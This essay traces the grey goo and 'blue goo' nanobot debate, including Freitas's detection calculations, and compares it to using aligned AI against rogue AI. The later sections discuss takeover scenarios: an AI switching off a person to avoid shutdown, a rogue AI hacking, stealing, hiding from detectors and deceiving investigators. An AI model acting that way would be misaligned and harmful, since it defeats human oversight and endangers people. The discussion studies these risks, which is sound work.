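# Blue goo: defensive nanobots as an analogy for AI that defends against rogue AI

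## Grey goo and the police machines proposed against it

Grey goo is a hypothetical disaster in which nanoscale replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves from materials around them, multiply out of control and consume the living world. Blue goo is a slang term for hypothetical police nanomachines that would find and stop grey goo. A nanomachine has parts the size of molecules, a few billionths of a meter across. Both ideas come from arguments about nanotechnology in the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has built either kind of machine.

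The idea has since also become an analogy. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence propose that aligned AI should protect the world from rogue AI, much as blue goo would protect it from grey goo. An aligned AI reliably does what its designers or users intend. A rogue AI acts against those intentions and outside human control. Both plans depend on whether people can trust the defenders and on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier when the two sides have equal skill and resources.

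### Drexler's warning

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, introduced the public to grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He observed that even the best technology of the time moved atoms in bulk, and he expected later machines to place them one by one. The key machine would be the assembler, a programmable device smaller than a cell that could bond molecules into almost any stable structure. As evidence that assemblers could exist, he cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from instructions on a strand of RNA.

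An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler. Drexler gave the example of a replicator that takes a thousand seconds, about seventeen minutes, to copy itself. Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or thirty-six doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw materials.

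Self-replicating nanobots in a bottle of chemicals would run out of raw material almost at once, but outside it they could also consume living things. Drexler feared that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat nearly anything could outcompete real ones, blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The time a defender has depends on the attacker's replication time, which is how long the attacker takes to multiply by a fixed factor.

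Such fears were older than the book. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace them to writers of the 1910s. They also quote a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought self-reproducing machines could end poverty but warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster." But they credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

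Drexler saw this as a problem for AI as well as nanotechnology. In his chapter on dangers, he treats replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as threats to people and to life on Earth, and in the chapter on strategy that follows, he makes nearly every argument about both. He also applied the defensive idea to AI. After listing cases in which one system keeps a similar one in check, such as institutions that control other institutions, he wrote that they suggest "AI systems can control AI systems." He gave this idea only one sentence and didn't explain how it would work, but it shows that the comparison between defensive nanomachines and defensive AI dates from the start of the debate.

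### Why he wanted a shield and not a ban

Drexler bases his remedy on the belief that nobody could stop either technology. Researchers who abstain leave the work to others. A country that bans the research at home gives up the lead, perhaps to a more repressive state. To suppress the research by force, one power would have to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals, and the world would then have to trust that power to suppress its own research too.

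He took a verifiable worldwide ban more seriously, but rejected it for two reasons. First, he could find no clear line to enforce. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, which sets the work apart from other industry, whereas biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so governments would struggle to agree on where to stop. Second, inspectors could not reliably find violations. Reactors and weapons plants are large, but dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software has no physical bulk, so no inspector could be sure that some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough. Freitas and Merkle added in 2004 that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defenses.

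Drexler did want selective delay, to buy time. One measure was the limited assembler, which could make approved products but not copies of itself. Another was the sealed assembler laboratory, a microscopic workspace from which nothing but information could leave. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, explains why such a seal might hold. A wall one centimeter thick around a device one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) wide is like a wall kilometers thick around a person.

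Drexler wanted the time gained to be used for building active shields, automated defenses that detect dangerous replicators and act against them. He compared them to white blood cells and contrasted them with a fixed wall. People would put the shields in place before any attack. This matters because an attacker multiplies freely during the detection delay, the time between its release and the defender's first response.

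Drexler explained how a shield would work with an example familiar to Cold War readers, defense against nuclear missiles. The system would detect the launch of a thousand missiles, assess it as a probable first strike, and try to destroy them. Because it would fire only at massive flights of missiles, its owners could not use it to attack anyone or to blockade space. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day, so it would be more like a mountain range than an army. Drexler therefore defined active shields broadly, as automated or semiautomated systems "designed to protect without threatening," and suggested that rival countries inspect the key designs and components, or build the shields jointly.

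This is the most attractive part of the proposal, but the missile example makes it look better than it is. A thousand missiles rising at once are unmistakable, so a simple, narrow rule is enough to identify them. A replicator in a handful of soil would be much harder to identify. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a much later chapter that returns to the active shield, acknowledges this difficulty. It says that nuclear tests are easy to monitor without prying into private lives, but that telling dangerous molecular machines from harmless ones would require surveillance at "almost unimaginable" levels. A shield that depends on so much surveillance is harder to describe as threatening nobody.

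Drexler saw no reason why assemblers should permanently favor attack. Immune systems, police forces and armies often succeed against opponents that resemble them, and a defender on home ground has prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. He admitted that the result of an open-ended arms race between powers that both had replicating assemblers would be hard to predict, but he thought no such race need happen. He expected the first power to reach the technology to gain an overwhelming lead and use it to keep others from catching up, so that the shield would face only what an attacker could gather in secret. If that power also had automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than people, it could make the equivalent of a million years of progress in one year.

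The optimism therefore depends on a very large head start, much of which AI would have to supply. Without that lead, only a list of encouraging precedents supports it. *Unbounding the Future*, published five years later, is more guarded. It assumes that someone will eventually escape regulation and make novel weapons, and it calls protective systems "by far the greatest challenge" of any it discusses.

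### Where the words "blue goo" come from

The joking name "blue goo" came a few years after Drexler's sober term. The earliest citation in Word Spy, Paul McFedries's online dictionary of new words, is from 1989. Its writer reasons that grey goo can hide indefinitely but must eventually do some damage, or it would not be grey goo. The writer therefore proposes filling the world with a high density of repair and defense machines that respond to the first sign of harm, but then asks about these "nanopolice": "Can they be trusted? Subverted?" An enemy could perhaps introduce a traitorous strain that multiplied faster than "the bugs in blue," displaced them, and then struck. The writer suggests the name "blue goo," with a question mark, only after raising this worry.

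McFedries prints the passage without its author's name. The glossary *Goos & Pastes*, on the site Nanotechnology Now, credits the term to Alan Lovejoy and adds that the idea was "apparently invented" in 1989. According to another line on McFedries's page, blue goo's success depends on getting and keeping a technological lead over the makers of grey goo. Drexler's argument depended on the same condition.

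From there the phrase passed into programmers' slang. In the Jargon File's joking entry for *blue goo*, the police machines prevent grey goo, clean up toxic waste, put ozone back into the stratosphere, cure bad breath and promote "truth, justice, and the American way." Dr. Seuss had used the words earlier, according to the entry, for something like bubblegum. The entry for *gray goo* describes the scenario as "easily refuted" by arguments about energy and the scarcity of some chemical elements.

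By 1997 the futurists on one mailing list were sorting goo by color. Anders Sandberg's *Re: goo hue* (1997) lists khaki goo for military nanotechnology and red goo for destructive machines released on purpose, whereas grey goo gets loose by accident. Sandberg, too, thought grey goo unlikely for reasons of energy and materials. In August of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *NANO: Goo color* (1997), used "blue goo" for "'munes", short for immune systems. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997), from another thread that month, Nick Bostrom mentioned plans for a paper on nanotechnology and strategy, and a correspondent pointed him to essays called "Police Nanites" by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later became two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, so the two debates involved some of the same people.

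Newspapers began writing about the goos after Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) appeared in the magazine *Wired*. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. One commentator in 2000, quoted by McFedries, did not want a government authority deciding which science was good and suggested blue goo as a remedy that the market might supply. Others found the subject funny. World Wide Words, a site about the English language, quotes the *Guardian* in July 2001 calling grey goo "wonderful and totally imaginary." The tone was much the same at the end of 2007, when a writer for Nanowerk (2007) introduced blue goo as the "nanocops of this new age." Blue goo also appears in the shared science fiction world of Orion's Arm, as an artificial immune system that works from lists of known-good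 and known-bad machines.

"Blue goo" never became a technical term. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the first attempt to quantify the threat, does not use it. Freitas preferred "global ecophagy," the eating of the environment, to "grey goo," and called the defending nanorobots "goodbots" and the attacking ones "badbots." Readers did apply the slang to his work. Robert Bradbury, in *Re: Army nanotech and scifi* (2002), described Freitas's scheme as blue goo that people could keep in local stockpiles and release only when sensors detected the heat of rapid replication.

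Chris Phoenix, who wrote much of the Nanotechnology Now glossary, reserved "goo" for masses of small machines that can replicate and called the rest "paste." By his usage, the label "blue goo" does not fit a stockpile of factory-made defenders that cannot copy themselves. He made the distinction because blue goo that did replicate might make too much of itself and would be hard to clean up, even if people wanted to replace it with a better version.

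### What became of the threat

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that early proposals had drawn too heavily on biology, and that building things atom by atom does not require tiny machines that move around, consume natural materials and replicate. Nanoscale tools can instead be fixed in place inside a factory the size of a desktop appliance, which joins small parts into larger ones until the product is finished. The press release in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) says that a tool removed from the factory would be inert, like a light bulb pulled from its socket. Such factories could still make more factories, so production could grow exponentially without any replicator that survives in the wild.

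If this is right, grey goo cannot arise by accident from ordinary manufacturing, because it would need several features that are hard to build and that no manufacturer would want. Phoenix's list in the glossary includes onboard control, chemical processing of whatever the machine consumes, and protection from the environment. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanobots Not Needed* (2005), a briefing that Mike Treder circulated, made the same argument to the press.

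The argument is strong against accidents but weaker against malice. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" while granting that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. Phoenix allowed that a few people might have reasons to build and release such a thing deliberately, though he thought it a poor weapon. Both men worried more about an arms race in powerful non-replicating weapons. For the remaining danger, their paper recommends prohibiting anything that resembles a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. This recommendation is in tension with Drexler's 1986 case against bans, and it resolves only half of his objection. Because free-roaming replicators are no longer a step toward useful products, there is now a clear place to draw the line, but an inspector would still have to find a microscopic violation.

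Drexler came to regret the name "grey goo." In 2004, he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, but he wished he had avoided such catchy alliteration. He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. Drexler (2008), in *No gooey nonsense*, described the scenarios as "popular fantasies" that grew out of a few quite different statements in his first book. His earlier account, that he had deliberately sketched a worst case, is closer to what the book contains.

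Both grey goo and the machines proposed to police it remain hypothetical. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for this technology, describes atomically precise manufacturing as "likely still many years off" in its later chapter on active shields.

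## How a nanobot defense would find and stop replicators

An active shield can work only if it detects replicators while there are still few enough to destroy. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (April 2000), Freitas tried to calculate how much warning defenders would get and how they could use it.

He started from the worst case, the smallest machine he could imagine that digests every kind of living matter. It would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it, it could turn the whole biosphere into copies of itself and waste sludge in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

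Freitas then looked for anything that would slow the replicators. Distance was a weak obstacle. Replicators from a single release would need about a month to cover the Earth by drifting on the wind, but an attacker who seeded a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Scarce elements might matter more. A shortage of sulfur could slow nanomachines built to the designs of the time by a factor of up to 41, although a designer might find a way to use less of it. Freitas relied on heat as the limit.

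### Finding an attack by its heat

Building replicators atom by atom gives off waste heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram built, roughly five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. So any given surface temperature limits how much heat the replicators can give off, and therefore how many kilograms they can build per second. The population grows exponentially until it reaches that limit. After that, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

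The table converts some of Freitas's results from seconds. It shows the shortest possible time for the last doubling, which depends on how hot the Earth gets and how much heat the replicators waste. His simplified Earth starts at about 8°C because he left out the greenhouse effect.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
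| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas assumed that climate scientists would immediately notice a warming of roughly 4°C. At 100 MJ per kilogram, an attack slow enough to add only that much heat would need about 20 months to finish. A faster attack would make the Earth hotter and be noticed sooner. If the attackers let the Earth reach 27°C, they would hit the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. The 20-month figure is, if anything, too short, because it matches the last doubling alone, while the seven months include the earlier slowed doublings. Counted the same way, the slow attack would take more than three years.

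An attacker could stay below the 4°C threshold by going even slower. But plants grow back, and Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace the regrowth. An attack that lasted for years would also give inspectors time to find the machines by sampling soil, water and air. Freitas recommended using satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments that build non-biological replicators able to forage for themselves, but not on software simulations of them, which he considered essential preparation.

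### How many defenders it takes

Defenders must also be able to stop the replicators they detect. Freitas argued that if both sides have equally good technology, goodbots have three advantages over badbots that are still multiplying. First, defenders can build overwhelming numbers of goodbots beforehand and station them where they may need them. Second, goodbots are more efficient because they only have to attack, while badbots must copy themselves and also hide or fight. Third, wrecking a complex machine takes less material, energy and time than building one, as when a small missile sinks a large ship. Freitas called this advantage leverage.

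He wanted the goodbots to be unable to replicate, if possible. Factories would make them in advance, so they would not spend effort copying themselves, and releasing them would add little risk to the environment.

In a deliberate attack, the badbots would probably first multiply as quietly as they could, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. Once the destruction starts, only preparation made beforehand still fully helps the defenders, so it is better to catch the badbots early, while there are few of them. Freitas calculated that five trillion badbots drilling through a human body could kill a person in one second, while a one-milligram dose, about 100 million of them, would take around 60 years.

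He also gave a condition for holding an outbreak steady, and it is easy to derive. In his growth law the badbots multiply by e, about 2.7, in each replication time. At any moment, then, they add new mass at a rate equal to their present mass divided by the replication time. If goodbots and badbots weigh the same, the goodbots remove mass at a rate equal to their own total mass divided by the time one of them needs to find and destroy one badbot. The outbreak stops growing when removal at least matches growth:

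goodbot mass ≥ (time to destroy one badbot ÷ replication time) × badbot mass

If a goodbot takes 10 seconds to find and destroy a badbot, and badbots take 1,000 seconds to replicate, then goodbots weighing 1% as much as the badbots (10 ÷ 1,000) are enough to hold them. This is very favorable to defense, but each search takes longer as the goodbots thin out the swarm and the remaining targets are farther apart. The ratio therefore gets worse, and the last badbots are the hardest to eliminate.

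Responding late does far more damage than killing slowly. Suppose nobody responds for an hour and nothing slows the attackers down. With a replication time of 1,000 seconds, they multiply about 37-fold, so a milligram of badbots becomes 37 milligrams, which less than half a milligram of goodbots can still hold. With a replication time of 100 seconds, they multiply about 4 × 10¹⁵-fold, and the milligram becomes some four million tonnes. The required ratio of goodbots to badbots is also higher, at 10%, so the defenders need about 400,000 tonnes of goodbots. A real outbreak at one spot would run out of food within reach long before reaching that mass, but seeds scattered over many sites would have much more room to grow.

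### Dust in the sky and monitors in every cell

Of the replicators Freitas considers, "gray dust" would leave a defense the least time to respond. These airborne replicators would build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. They would need to consist almost wholly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which he thought very difficult but possible in theory. With a replication time of about 46 minutes, the descendants of one machine would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, enough for the instruments of the time to detect. They would black out the sky completely 3.5 hours later.

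Freitas proposed that defenders launch 88 kilograms of non-replicating goodbots from each of a million sites, about one per town. Together, the goodbots would spread a fine mesh around the Earth and sweep it down through the air. One sweep takes about 24 hours, far longer than the 3.5 hours of warning, but Freitas argued that the defense would still catch up because the dust gets its energy from sunlight. Once the dust has blacked out the sky, extra machines only shade one another, so growth stops being exponential and continues at a constant rate. At that rate, the dust would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere.

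Hal Finney, a programmer and one of the paper's first critics, doubted this plan because the defenders would have to start again if the net missed any replicators. Freitas's own figures support him. One survivor could darken the sky again in two days, since cleaning the air lets the sunlight back in and restarts exponential growth. During a 24-hour sweep, any survivors in full sun would multiply about 4 × 10¹³-fold, so each pass would have to catch practically every replicator. Freitas also described a faster filter, with 10,000 times as much mesh, that would process the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The dust would grow by only about 40% in that time, so even an imperfect filter could outpace it, but the mesh would weigh some 44 million tonnes. The claim that defense catches up with gray dust therefore holds only for the faster filter, not for the daily sweep.

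The other case is a permanent watch over all living things larger than bacteria. Freitas estimated that these organisms contain about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. Inspecting every cell for 100 seconds once a year would take about 10²¹ monitors. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic meters and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of the power that humans generated at the time. If a milligram of badbots infested a large redwood, the monitors would encounter the first one within about a tenth of a second.

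Yearly visits would be frequent enough to stop something that multiplies in minutes, because there are so many monitors. An infestation that started from one machine with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would number around 30,000 when a monitor first ran into one of them, about three hours after release, and would still weigh far less than a milligram. The calculation assumes that the monitor recognizes the badbot and that the badbot doesn't try to avoid it.

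### The argument on the Extropians list

In May 2000 Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, posted a link to it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. Finney (2000) replied with a long critique, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, in which he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but did not believe the conclusion.

Finney objected in part to the 100 MJ figure, which was Drexler's estimate for machines whose designers had not tried to save energy. A stealthy attacker would try hard to save it. Freitas himself reported that plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ, the seven months of warning would shrink to about three weeks.

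Bradbury answered that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, and that very efficient machines would have to work slowly. He added that the number of months of warning hardly matters if the defenses are ready, because deploying them should take days to weeks. Slower copying would add little warning time, though, because at 10 MJ and 27°C the heat ceiling already stretches the last doubling to 12 days. A machine that took an hour to copy itself would leave defenders about the same three weeks, which is uncomfortably close to Bradbury's own estimate for deployment. Defenders would get the longer warning times only against crude, inefficient replicators.

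Finney also objected that Freitas had matched advanced goodbots against primitive badbots. The goodbots would inspect every cell on Earth, one of the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology anyone could think of, while the badbots were less efficient than grass. By the time anyone built such a shield, Finney wrote, "gray goo could have wiped out the world ten times over." Bradbury replied that the shield would start with simple heat sensors and gas measurements and improve along with the threat. This is a fair answer about detection, but it leaves open what would destroy the badbots in the early years, before the advanced goodbots exist.

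Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Finney and added that Freitas's battles were too tidy. He wrote that military replicators would not wait for a net to sweep them up, and that if sentries in the body can detect intruders, the intruders can detect the sentries and hide. He compared the analysis to studying a computer's transistors and concluding that the Internet is secure. He doubted that people could "win a cracker's war in physical reality" when they cannot reliably protect their own computers, where they control every byte.

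He also had a more technical objection to the gray dust figures. Freitas mostly assumed that a single bond broken by ultraviolet light disables a replicator, so it must carry a thick shield, which makes it larger and slower to copy. That assumption is cautious for judging whether such a machine could work at all, but it risks underestimating how fast the worst one could multiply.

Bradbury thought existing sensors could already pick up very small hot spots, and that with enough monitoring, people would know the day anyone released badbots. He argued that machines of this size usually detect each other by touch, so a hiding badbot and a goodbot would notice each other at the same moment. The goodbot could then call for reinforcements, while the badbot might have none nearby. He thought computer security was poor because its failures were merely annoying, and that people would demand better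 from systems whose failure could kill them.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the nets and the cell monitors, which depend on catching machines that a clever enemy designed to escape them. It is weaker against heat detection, because replicators cannot build a large population without warming their surroundings, however well designed they are. Heat detection still works only if the heat shows in time, and on this point Finney had a better argument than any in his first message.

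If the attackers scatter billions of seeds before any of them starts to grow, the heat comes from everywhere at once, with no single hot spot to find. Finney calculated that the replicators would make up only about 0.0001% of living matter when they gave off enough heat to warm the Earth by 4°C. Six or seven doublings later, or about ten minutes at 100 seconds per doubling, they would give off enough to bring it to the boiling point of water. The temperature would lag behind because air, soil and water take time to warm, but this would also delay any alarm based on temperature. Better instruments would not help much. Finney noted that an exponentially growing attack that is obvious now was undetectable a few minutes or an hour ago, and that nobody can destroy billions of hot spots.

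In reply, Bradbury said that he had meant the satellites mainly for accidents, which start in one place. For deliberate attacks, he proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to sample air and water for the chemical by-products of replication. He expected replicators to spread unevenly, since deserts and polar regions have little material for them to consume. He also doubted that anyone irrational enough to want such an attack would have the resources for it. His last resorts were nuclear weapons and bunkers. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, objected that a proper defense would need sensors and supplies across the whole landscape, and Bradbury conceded that a "surgical" defense might not be available.

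This objection refutes Freitas's conclusion that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection and effective defense. The million-site release that Finney built on comes from Freitas's own discussion of how replicators spread. Freitas's claim remains plausible for an accident at one site, or for crude machines that spread slowly.

A few days later, Peter McCluskey wrote to a different mailing list that the heat argument has a gap, because replicators need not digest everything they destroy. They could turn 10% of the nearby living matter into copies and cut up the rest to store for later, which might let the destruction spread ten times faster than Freitas's limit suggests. McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hard part, because people see wildfires and invasions early and still fail to contain them.

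### Which comes first, the weapon or the shield

Even a sound design fails if the attack comes before anyone has built it. In *Existential Risks*, which cites Freitas's paper, Bostrom (2002) judged a destructive nanobot "considerably easier" to develop than an effective shield, and therefore expected a period of vulnerability between the two. He offered no calculation, but Freitas's figures are consistent with his judgment. The attacker needs one working replicator of perhaps 70 million atoms, while the defender needs 10²¹ monitors or a net around the planet. Freitas's three advantages for the defender, especially preparation, apply only after the defender has finished building.

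Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, still thought countermeasures were feasible but said they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Soon afterward he found a possible reason why replicators might be harder to build than defenses. His calculations gave some evidence that the chemical reactions for assembling diamond, the usual material in these designs, work very reliably near −190°C but may go wrong at room temperature. A factory can refrigerate its workspace, but a microscopic replicator in the open would have to build at the surrounding temperature, with little room for checking errors, and one misplaced atom could ruin the copy. Freitas called this possibility "thermal censorship" and asked for $30,000 to study it. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008), a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, began raising the money, citing what it called preliminary evidence.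 If Freitas is right, diamond-based grey goo could not spread in the wild, although replicators made from other materials might.

Bostrom wanted governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defenses would be in place before many independent powers could attack. If a country refused to accept controls on assemblers during the vulnerable period, he thought other states should be ready to use force as a last resort. He also hoped superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be developed before nanotechnology. Superintelligence would bring its own dangers, but he expected people to have to face those eventually, and it could shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defense.

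## Whether aligned AI could keep up with rogue AI

Proposals for defensive AI rarely, if ever, use the words "blue goo," and no particular author deserves credit for the comparison, but the arguments for defensive AI and defensive nanobots have a similar structure. Drexler wrote in 1986 that AI systems could control AI systems but did not explain how. Since 2019 several well-known researchers and writers have developed the idea in more detail, and their critics have raised some of the same doubts that Finney and Yudkowsky raised about nanobots.

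### The case for defensive AI

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece arguing against fears of an AI takeover. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public online argument that followed. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the machine off, and it can switch that person off first, its best plan for getting the coffee includes switching the person off, even though nobody gave it a desire for power.

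LeCun replied that designers would build in safeguards. If those failed, he said, people could build a second machine solely to neutralize the first, and with similar computing resources it would win every time "because specialized machines always beat general ones." When another AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio, described these defenders as military robots, LeCun compared them instead to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. Zador thought that well-armed "protector robots" would also deter other robots from killing people by making it riskier.

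Luke Muehlhauser quotes LeCun's half-joking reason for his confidence, which is that a malevolent AI has to spend some of its resources on taking over the world, while a narrow AI can spend all of its resources on destroying the malevolent one. Freitas gave goodbots the same advantage over badbots, which have to copy themselves and hide as well as fight. The argument suits nanobots better because a goodbot has only one kind of target. A rogue AI could attack through software, through biology or by talking people into helping it, and a machine that can counter all of these is no longer narrow. LeCun thought the discussion was premature until somebody had the beginnings of a design for such AI.

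Bengio later took the danger more seriously. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he wrote that people could lose control of powerful AI systems that act in the world unchecked. In 2023 he also proposed a network of publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories that would build safe AI and use it to prepare defenses against rogue systems. Like Drexler's active shield, these defenses would have to exist before an attack.

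Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more detailed case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

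Buterin roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He thought that a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But in a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so the disease would still spread after a tenfold reduction and would stop only near the top of his range. An engineered disease could be even harder to stop. Still, the defense doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

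Buterin's defense works only if the leading AI does not control all the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack every country's defenses at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He admits he is more optimistic than most security experts about defending against hacking. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug finder, the attacker will find many flaws, but once such tools are widely available, developers can find and fix the flaws before releasing the software. He wants people to counter manipulation with AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests.

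Drexler's shield depended on a leading power so far ahead that it could keep everyone else from catching up. Buterin thinks such a lead makes defense unrealistic, because nobody could then correct the leader if it turned out to be misaligned. He would also rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves. Most of his measures make people and computers harder to attack, which is closer to vaccination than to blue goo.

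### Copying the winning strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If people and their aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AIs control 1%, the aligned AIs can copy any strategy the unaligned ones use to gain influence, with more resources behind it. People should therefore keep about 99% of the influence over the future and can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from game theory, where a similar argument proves that the second player in certain games has no winning strategy, since the first player could adopt it.

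Christiano offered this as an approximation and listed ways it could fail. Aligning an AI may be too hard, or may make it less capable. People may care less about the distant future than a rogue AI does, and so spend resources that it would save. Some may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. People can also be easier to threaten or manipulate than the AIs they compete with.

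Even a small loss of capability matters if growth is exponential. Suppose rogue AIs double their resources every 10 days, while aligned AIs take 11 days because their owners check their work. If the aligned AIs start with 99 times the resources, the rogue AIs need about 6.6 extra doublings to catch up. They gain one every 110 days, so they catch up in about two years. The defenders might find and stop them in that time, but a large initial majority would not protect the defenders indefinitely.

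The assumption also barely applies to a sudden first strike, because the defenders cannot copy a surprise attack after it has killed them. Copying would not help either if the attack makes the Earth uninhabitable, because the aligned side needs living people and a rogue AI may not. Christiano's argument is most convincing for a slow competition over money, computers and political influence, where both sides can see what works and have time to imitate it.

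### Why the defenders might lose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that good AIs may fail to stop bad ones even if they are just as capable. His reasons include caution, people's lack of trust in their own AIs, and attacks that are easier than the defenses against them.

Caution and distrust slow the defenders down. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* gives the example of people who let their AIs follow only simple, predictable instructions, such as shooting a particular robot. That restriction might lose them the war if the enemy runs its whole campaign at superhuman speed. Lifting it means handing the war over to AI, and people might then have to keep building and empowering ever stronger systems in case a rogue one is still hiding. Freitas's goodbots pose less of this problem, because people could decide in advance what a goodbot should destroy and then leave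 it to work.

The law also restrains defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, posted on an online forum in 2025, examines what aligned AI could legally do about a hostile one. A private AI security company would have few powers outside its clients' computers. An AI police force could act only inside its own country and only after the attacker had broken a law, so it couldn't act against an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion. An AI army or secret service could act abroad, but other countries might treat that as an act of war. A rogue AI, by contrast, can steal money, break into computers and hire people with the proceeds. The analysis also lists some lawful advantages for defenders, such as money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities.

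The forum analysis then compares attack and defense in several domains, including biology, computer security, information and physical infrastructure. It rates biology as strongly favoring attack at present, though it calls all its ratings speculative. Its "single domain theorem" holds that if attackers can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover, the whole defense has failed. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether any single domain is enough. Buterin thinks biology would not be, provided the world installs the filters and sensors he proposes in time. The forum analysis recommends many overlapping defenses, so that one catches what another misses, but concludes that the balance remains uncertain and that rogue AI could threaten human survival even if researchers knew how to align AI.

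In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected a nanotechnological immune system to protect people from runaway nanobots. But he thought no purely technical defense would work against a hostile AI, reasoning that a greater intelligence can always find a way around what a lesser one has built. This is a serious objection to any shield that people design once and leave in place. It is weaker when the defender is an AI about as capable as the attacker, which is what LeCun, Christiano and Buterin have in mind. Also, if a correct mathematical proof shows that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, even a more intelligent attacker can't find one there, though it can still look for something the proof left out or trick the person who holds the password.

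### Where software differs from nanobots

A rogue AI might spread faster than any replicator. It could copy itself in the time it takes to send a large file, whereas even Freitas's fastest badbot needs about 100 seconds and a supply of raw material. But each copy of a powerful AI needs expensive computers to run on, which the AI must steal, rent or build. Defenders who control most of the world's computers can limit the number of copies and switch off any machine where they find one.

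Rogue AI is harder to detect than rogue replicators. Heat was Freitas's best means of detecting replicators because they cannot multiply without giving it off. Computers give off heat too, but a data center running a rogue AI is no hotter than one doing equally intensive ordinary work. Investigators have to look for unusual network traffic, unexplained computer use or suspicious log entries, and an intelligent attacker can disguise all of these and lie to the investigators.

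Defenders also cannot rely on a detector that never changes. In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that AI could help set the objectives of other AI, much as one part of a generative adversarial network judges another part's output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work. A rogue AI that can study a fixed detector could likewise learn its weaknesses.

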